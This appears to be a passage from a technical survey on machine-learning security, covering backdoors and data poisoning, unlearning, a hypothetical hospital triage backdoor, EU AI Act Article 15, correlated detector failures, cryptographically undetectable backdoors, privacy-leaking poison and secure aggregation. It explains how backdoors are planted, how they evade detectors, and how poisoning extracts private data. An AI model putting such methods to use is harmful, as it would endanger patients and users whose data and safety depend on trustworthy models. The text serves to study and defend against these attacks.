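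Other researchers have studied the more realistic case in which the developer has found only some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the parameters most important to the known poison, removed a BadNets backdoor when the developer knew just 10% of the poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) built on SSD and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's behaviour.

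These results are consistent with those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who tested SSD among eight methods and found that it failed against other kinds of poison. *MUBox* (2025), a later comparison of unlearning methods, also found that success varied significantly with the type of attack and its settings, even when the developer had identified the poison. Retraining is the safer choice for a small classifier. Developers of large language models have more reason to want an alternative, but they can't assume that a method tested on one backdoor will remove another.

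Attackers can also exploit unlearning, the procedure used to remove bad data's influence from a model. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the model's owner runs an unlearning procedure. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld attacked unlearning methods that come with a proof that the deleted data's influence has been removed, within a limited approximation error. These methods retrain the model when the error exceeds the limit. Deleting the attackers' data increases the error, so the model has to be retrained more often, which takes a lot of computation.

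### A poisoning incident in the triage system

Suppose a hospital's triage model defers patients to nurses when its confidence is below 0.9. The nurses can assess 400 deferred patients a week and misjudge 5% of them. Before the last round of training, the hospital bought a batch of old case records that an attacker had poisoned. When a certain phrase appears on the intake form, the model now rates the patient as able to wait, with high confidence.

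One week, the phrase appears on the forms of 20 patients who need urgent care. Without it, the model would have rated 15 of them correctly and left the other five to the nurses, who would also have judged them correctly. The table compares that week with a normal week and other situations the hospital might face.

| Mode | Answered automatically | Deferred to nurses | Not assessed in time | Given the wrong urgency |
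|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 800 | 200 | 0 | 26 |
| Backdoor in use | 805 | 195 | 0 | 46 |
| Forced abstention | 300 | 700 | 300 | 26 |
| Checklist, with extra nurses | 300 | 700 | 0 | 65 |
| Last year's model | 700 | 300 | 0 | 36 |
| Model retrained without the poison | 800 | 200 | 0 | 26 |

The backdoor slightly increases coverage, so a manager who tracks only abstentions will think the model has improved. In a forced-abstention attack, the number of wrong ratings stays normal, but 300 patients don't get an assessment in time. The hospital therefore has to monitor both wrong ratings and the queue of patients waiting for assessment.

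Containment limits the harm from the backdoor. The model can reorder the queue but can't send anyone home, and a nurse checks every waiting patient once an hour, so the 20 patients wait at most an extra hour before someone notices their condition. These checks also expose the attack, because the nurses keep finding seriously ill patients whom the model had confidently rated as able to wait.

The hospital turns the model off and uses a paper checklist, which classifies anyone with a dangerous pulse, temperature or blood pressure as urgent and refers everyone else to a nurse. The checklist gets 30 of its 300 cases wrong and the nurses get 35 of their 700 wrong, for a total of 65 errors, compared with 46 when the backdoor was active.

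Switching to the checklist is still the right decision because its mistakes mostly involve treating people sooner than they need, while all 20 of the backdoor's victims need urgent care. The number of victims could also grow. If the phrase appeared on the forms of more than 39 patients who need urgent care a week, the poisoned model would make more errors than the checklist, whose results don't depend on the phrase.

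The purchase records show that last year's model is older than the poisoned batch, so the hospital can roll back to it. That model misjudges 3% of the cases it answers and defers more cases than the current one, but the nurses can handle 300 deferred cases a week without extra staff. Meanwhile, the developer retrains the current model without the batch.

If the developer had tried to save money by training the poisoned model further on clean records, its results on ordinary cases might have returned to normal while the phrase still triggered the attack. The hospital should test any repaired model on the 20 forms that exposed the attack before putting it into use.

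### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not oblige every provider to have a fallback.

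The rules on attacks are firmer. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, poisoning of pretrained components, misleading inputs and confidentiality attacks. The article doesn't name model inversion, but an attack that reconstructs private training data would normally count as a confidentiality attack. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs.

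Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets no maximum success rate for an attack and no minimum performance during one, so a provider could report high accuracy on clean data for a model with a backdoor. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* and want closer links between the legal terms and machine-learning research.

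None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal in July, left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but postponed its application. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, and the National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the later date. A triage system could fall into both groups, in which case its provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law.

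Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly after it. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Under the amendments, a system that meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. For AI in regulated products, the amendments also allow the Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify how.

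## Why defended models can still fail suddenly

A hospital might use three detectors to check incoming forms for triggers. If each misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, an attack gets past all three only 0.1% of the time. Engineers use this kind of calculation for parts that wear out at random, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If the attacker finds one form that all three detectors miss, the attack works every time.

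If each random variation of an input has a 0.1% chance of getting past the detectors, an attacker who submits 1,000 of them has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then keep using the form that worked, which raises the success rate from 0.1% to 100% even though the detectors haven't changed.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The 0.1% estimate may be wrong even before anyone searches for a weakness. Suppose the three detectors share a blind spot that covers 5% of attacks, perhaps because their developers trained them on the same examples. If each detector also misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks, it misses 10% overall. Together the three miss about 5%, which is 50 times that estimate. Testing each detector separately wouldn't reveal this, so the hospital would have to run all three on the same attacks and count how often they all fail.

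Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A second comparison covered 349 models on questions that mostly had ten possible answers. There, two wrong models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

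Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A buyer who wants two independent models therefore can't rely on choosing different suppliers.

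*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) objects that claims of excessive agreement depend on how much agreement we would expect from unrelated models. Two models may both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones without influencing each other. Kim and colleagues' measure avoids part of this problem because it is based only on which wrong answer the models chose, though some wrong answers may be more tempting than others. The objection matters less for security, because if all the detectors fail on hard cases, an attacker will choose hard cases, whatever the reason for the agreement.

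These were ordinary mistakes, not attacks. Geiping and colleagues' poisoning experiments give more direct evidence that using different designs provides some protection, but an attacker can reduce it by preparing the poison on several designs at once. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. An operator could look for such models and combine them, but would still have to check that they respond differently to attacks.

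### Many products on one base model

Organisations that buy different products may still depend on the same pretrained model. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2022 that a shared base model passes its biases on to every application built on it. A backdoor can spread the same way, which is why Ghitu and Wicker's 500 voting models did not protect against poisoned pretraining data.

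Suppose 50 hospitals each use a triage model that has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor. On average, one hospital is affected. If the 50 models are independent, the chance that more than five have a backdoor is below one in 1,000. If all 50 come from the same base model and inherit any backdoor in it, there is a 2% chance that every hospital is affected at once. The average is still one, but when every hospital is affected, there is no neighbouring hospital with a working system to take some of the patients. Fine-tuning might remove the backdoor from some of the models, so the real risk probably lies between these two cases.

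### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A bank might pay another company to train a model that approves loans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company could keep secret control over the bank's decisions. With a secret key, the company could get any application approved by making a tiny change to it.

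The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" assumes that one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, for every training procedure there is a way to add a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the model.

The construction uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds to the model a signature check that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Even someone who has seen many such inputs can't make a new one.

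This construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who can read the parameters. A second theorem covers that case, but only for certain simple networks. In one of them, the first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a specially designed distribution and otherwise trains the network honestly on the client's data. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers think, no efficient algorithm can tell this network from one built without tampering, even with all the parameters and training data.

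A degradation curve doesn't reveal these backdoors because they cause no gradual loss of accuracy. The bank's model is as accurate as one without a backdoor until someone with the key uses it. Tests of adversarial robustness don't help either. Given any procedure that trains perfectly robust classifiers, an attacker could produce a classifier that looks just as robust but gives the wrong answer on any input the attacker slightly changes.

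The second theorem is far from covering the models companies use today, in which every layer is trained. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a general model can be undetectable to someone with the parameters. They did prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but further gradient training never changes it. This would protect a backdoor from clean fine-tuning, though a buyer would have good reason to be suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

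### Attackers who can only add data

Both theorems are about an attacker who runs the training or controls its random numbers. Someone who posts poisoned web pages can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think poisoning would probably be detectable, because defences such as Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures can find it. This is a guess, and some attacks have since evaded spectral signatures.

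Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more limited result about attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such a backdoor works on new inputs only if the model learns the attacker's rule for which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too complicated for the defender to learn this way is also too complicated for the poisoned model to learn.

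To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers. The trigger depended on the number at a single secret position in one version and on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers in the other. Accuracy in the table averages the success rates on inputs with and without the trigger, so 50% is chance.

| Secret rule | Accuracy of the backdoor on new inputs | Accuracy of the defender's reconstruction |
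|---|---|---|
| One position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Weighted sum of all positions | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

The models had memorised most of the poisoned examples for the second rule, but couldn't apply it to new ones.

The proof assumes that the defender has the model's parameters and plenty of examples with the trigger, but a hospital has no such examples before the first attack. Kaneko also tried to get them using an existing method that searches a model for triggers. This worked fairly well when the trigger consisted of up to eight strings that all had to appear together, but usually failed with ten. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs to suit a secret rule. It therefore doesn't show that a hospital could detect a poisoned model before an attack, although it gives some hope of working out the trigger afterwards.

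### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares defences that remove backdoors without detecting them to washing our hands without first checking for germs.

Suppose a program should triple a number from 0 to 99 and return the last two digits of the result, but an attacker has changed its answer for 6. The user splits 6 into two numbers that add up to 6 or 106, such as 40 and 66, and enters those instead. The program returns 20 and 98, which add up to 118, and the last two digits are the correct answer, 18. If the user picks the first number at random, the split has only a 2 in 100 chance of including the corrupted input. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

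The method works because tripling has a known structure that lets the user work out one answer from two others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers come close to a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simpler functions, including shallow decision trees. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models, but nobody knows how to split a photograph of a face into two random photographs whose labels reveal the label of the original.

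Averaging over noisy copies of an input, as in Jin and colleagues' majority vote, works on any kind of task but gives weaker protection against backdoors. An attacker who controls the model can corrupt its answers for the whole area around a chosen input, so most of the noisy copies also get the wrong answer. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested another approach, in which the company proves cryptographically that it ran the agreed training program. The client would also have to make sure that the random numbers used in training were truly random. This doesn't help a client who relies on the company to design the training.

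### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

The attacks above make a model give wrong answers, but an attacker can also use poisoned data to learn about other people's records. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) combined poisoning with membership inference, attribute inference and training-data extraction.

The simplest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier that returns the most common label among the three training examples closest to an input. To learn whether a particular picture is in the training data, an attacker adds two copies of it, one with the right label and one with a wrong label, and a nearly identical picture with the same wrong label. The attacker can then get a certain answer by querying the classifier once with the original picture. The classifier returns the right label if the original is in the data, because the three closest examples are then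 the original and its two copies, and the wrong label if it isn't, because the three closest are then all the attacker's.

A similar attack works on neural networks, although they are less predictable. Tramèr and colleagues added several copies of a picture to CIFAR-10, all with the same wrong label. If the original was also in the training data, its correct label conflicted with the copies and had an unusually large effect on the model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio test identified 59% of the targeted training pictures when eight copies were added, compared with 7% without poisoning.

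Poisoning had the greatest effect on the pictures that had been safest. For the 5% hardest to identify, four copies raised the test's success rate from 0.1% to 43%. For the 5% easiest to identify, the rate was already 73% and hardly changed. Without poisoning, only a small group of patients in Knolle and colleagues' medical datasets was highly exposed. An attacker who can add to the training data may be able to expose an ordinary patient too.

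The same idea worked on other kinds of data:

- **Personal attributes:** the attacker tried to infer people's gender from a model that predicts income. Without poison, the attack did worse than a guess based on general statistics. With at least four poisoned copies of each record, it did better.
- **Secret numbers:** the attacker tried to recover a six-digit number from a small language model. Choosing the text before the number and adding 64 poisoned passages reduced the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230.

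To test whether a picture was in the training data, the attacker must already have it or a similar one. In the language-model tests, poisoning helped only if the attacker knew at least the last eight tokens before the secret. Tramèr and colleagues also didn't try to hide the poison, and a reviewer might well notice eight mislabeled copies of one picture. Limiting how much loss any one example can contribute made the attack on individual pictures much weaker, and differential privacy would provably limit it.

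### Pretrained models that store their users' data

Many developers download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on private data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that the model's supplier can alter it beforehand so that fine-tuning copies some of that data into its parameters.

They call the mechanism a data trap. It relies on the same division that recovers a record from a shared gradient in federated learning. In the earlier example, the record (3, 5) produced the gradients (6, 10) and 2. With a step size of 0.1, training changes the two weights by −0.6 and −1.0 and the remaining parameter by −0.2. Dividing the first two changes by the third recovers (3, 5). Later training steps would normally mix this record with many others, but a data trap responds to very few inputs, and its first update is designed to switch it off, so the record stays in the parameters until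 training ends.

Feng and Tramèr built traps into two widely used models, one for images and one for text, and recovered dozens of recognisable pictures and sentences from the fine-tuning data. Recovering them required access to the fine-tuned parameters. With queries alone, they could tell with certainty whether a chosen example was in the data, and they recovered whole pictures from a small network in under 10,000 queries.

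Feng and Tramèr also tested membership inference on models that contained traps and were fine-tuned with DP-SGD, and the leakage came close to the theoretical limit. They conclude that values of ε above 8 are unsafe if the developer doesn't trust the supplier of the model. The differential privacy guarantee still held in these tests, but it is very weak when ε is that large. Hayes and colleagues' experiments might encourage developers to accept a large ε anyway, because their reconstruction attacks on finished models failed at every reasonable privacy setting.

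A trap that fails to switch off can ruin the model during fine-tuning, and Feng and Tramèr report results only from runs where this didn't happen. The traps also reduced accuracy somewhat, and the researchers tested them only on models in which every layer was fine-tuned. A separate paper, also called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), used poisoned pretrained models to strengthen membership inference. It recommends that model suppliers publish checksums, which would expose altered copies of a trustworthy model but wouldn't help if the original supplier were the attacker.

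### Encrypted updates and hidden poison

Organisations can use secure multi-party computation to train a model together without showing each other their data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this doesn't stop a participant from choosing harmful data. In their test, one of two participants gave every picture in its half of the data the same label. The encryption still worked as intended, but the finished model leaked more about the other participant's data. The poisoner could identify half of the other's training pictures with a false-alarm rate of 3%, compared with 24% without poisoning.

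Federated learning often uses a related method called secure aggregation. Pairs of clients agree on random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers cancel out in the total, so the server can compute the sum of the updates but can't read individual updates. This protects clients from the gradient inversion attacks described earlier.

Secure aggregation also prevents the server from looking for poison. In the earlier example, four clients sent updates of about 1 and a fifth sent −100. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, −96, and has to use it or start again. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no fixed weighted sum of updates can withstand even one malicious client. The trimmed mean, the median and Krum all need the individual updates. According to *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate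 Distributed Coded Computing* (2026), such defences usually assume that the server can read these updates, which leaves the clients open to inversion.

Several groups have tried to provide both kinds of protection. In *RoFL* (2021), each client uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the server that its update is below a size limit without revealing the update. If the limit is 2, the malicious client in the example can send −2 at worst, and the average is 0.4 instead of −19.2. The four honest clients average 1.0, so the attacker still does some damage. *RoFL* found that size limits blocked many attacks but did little against those that exploit memorisation. An attacker who keeps every update small and plausible, as in *A Little Is Enough*, would also pass the check.

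*DSFL* (2025) uses two servers and adds up client updates within groups. In general, a server that sees each group's total can compare the groups and discard a suspicious one. Larger groups reveal less about each client, but they make the attacker harder to find and force the server to discard more honest updates.

### Data that nobody can take back

Retraining without the poisoned data repaired the hospital's triage model, but if the attacker had also extracted patient records, retraining would not have undone that leak. Suppose ten records leak each day and the hospital notices after 30 days. Fixing the model stops the leak, but the attacker still has 300 records. Patients can't replace a leaked genome or diagnosis the way a bank replaces a stolen card number.

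Removing the most exposed records before training a new version may not be enough to protect the remaining patients. *SoK*, the survey by Wen and colleagues, cites evidence of a "privacy onion effect", in which the risks from memorisation persist after a developer removes the outliers.

Publishing a model's parameters is hard to undo. Smith and colleagues' improved inversion attacks recovered far more from most defended face classifiers than the standard attack had. A developer who had published such a classifier because it did well against the standard attack couldn't recall the copies, and anyone who kept one could use the better attack on it, or an attack invented later.

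### What attackers' costs and containment can solve

Many of these results depend on advantages that few real attackers have. Someone who poisons web pages may get only one attempt each time a company trains a model, can't see the company's filters, and may not learn whether the attempt worked. Feng and Tramèr's attacker has to persuade a victim to use the prepared model and then get access to the fine-tuned version.

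An attacker who can choose the fault may still need many tries to find one that works. With a success rate of 0.1%, getting past the hospital's three detectors takes 1,000 tries on average. If the hospital blocks an account after 20 rejected forms, the attacker needs about 50 accounts, and someone may notice. But an attacker who has copies of the detectors can search in private and submit only the form that works, so blocking accounts gives much less protection when the defences are public.

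Containment is a better answer to hidden backdoors and to detectors that fail together, because it doesn't depend on detecting anything. In the triage example, the nurses' hourly checks limit the extra delay even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable and every scanner has missed it. The model still fails suddenly, but the checks limit the harm to each patient. They would also work in all 50 hospitals that share a base model, as long as none replaces the nurse with a second product built on that model.

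Containment reduces the damage from a leak only if it is in place beforehand. Restricting an assistant to one ward's records limits how many can leak, but the hospital can't get back those that do. Neither containment nor the effort an attack requires removes the conflict in federated learning between hiding clients' updates and checking them for poison.
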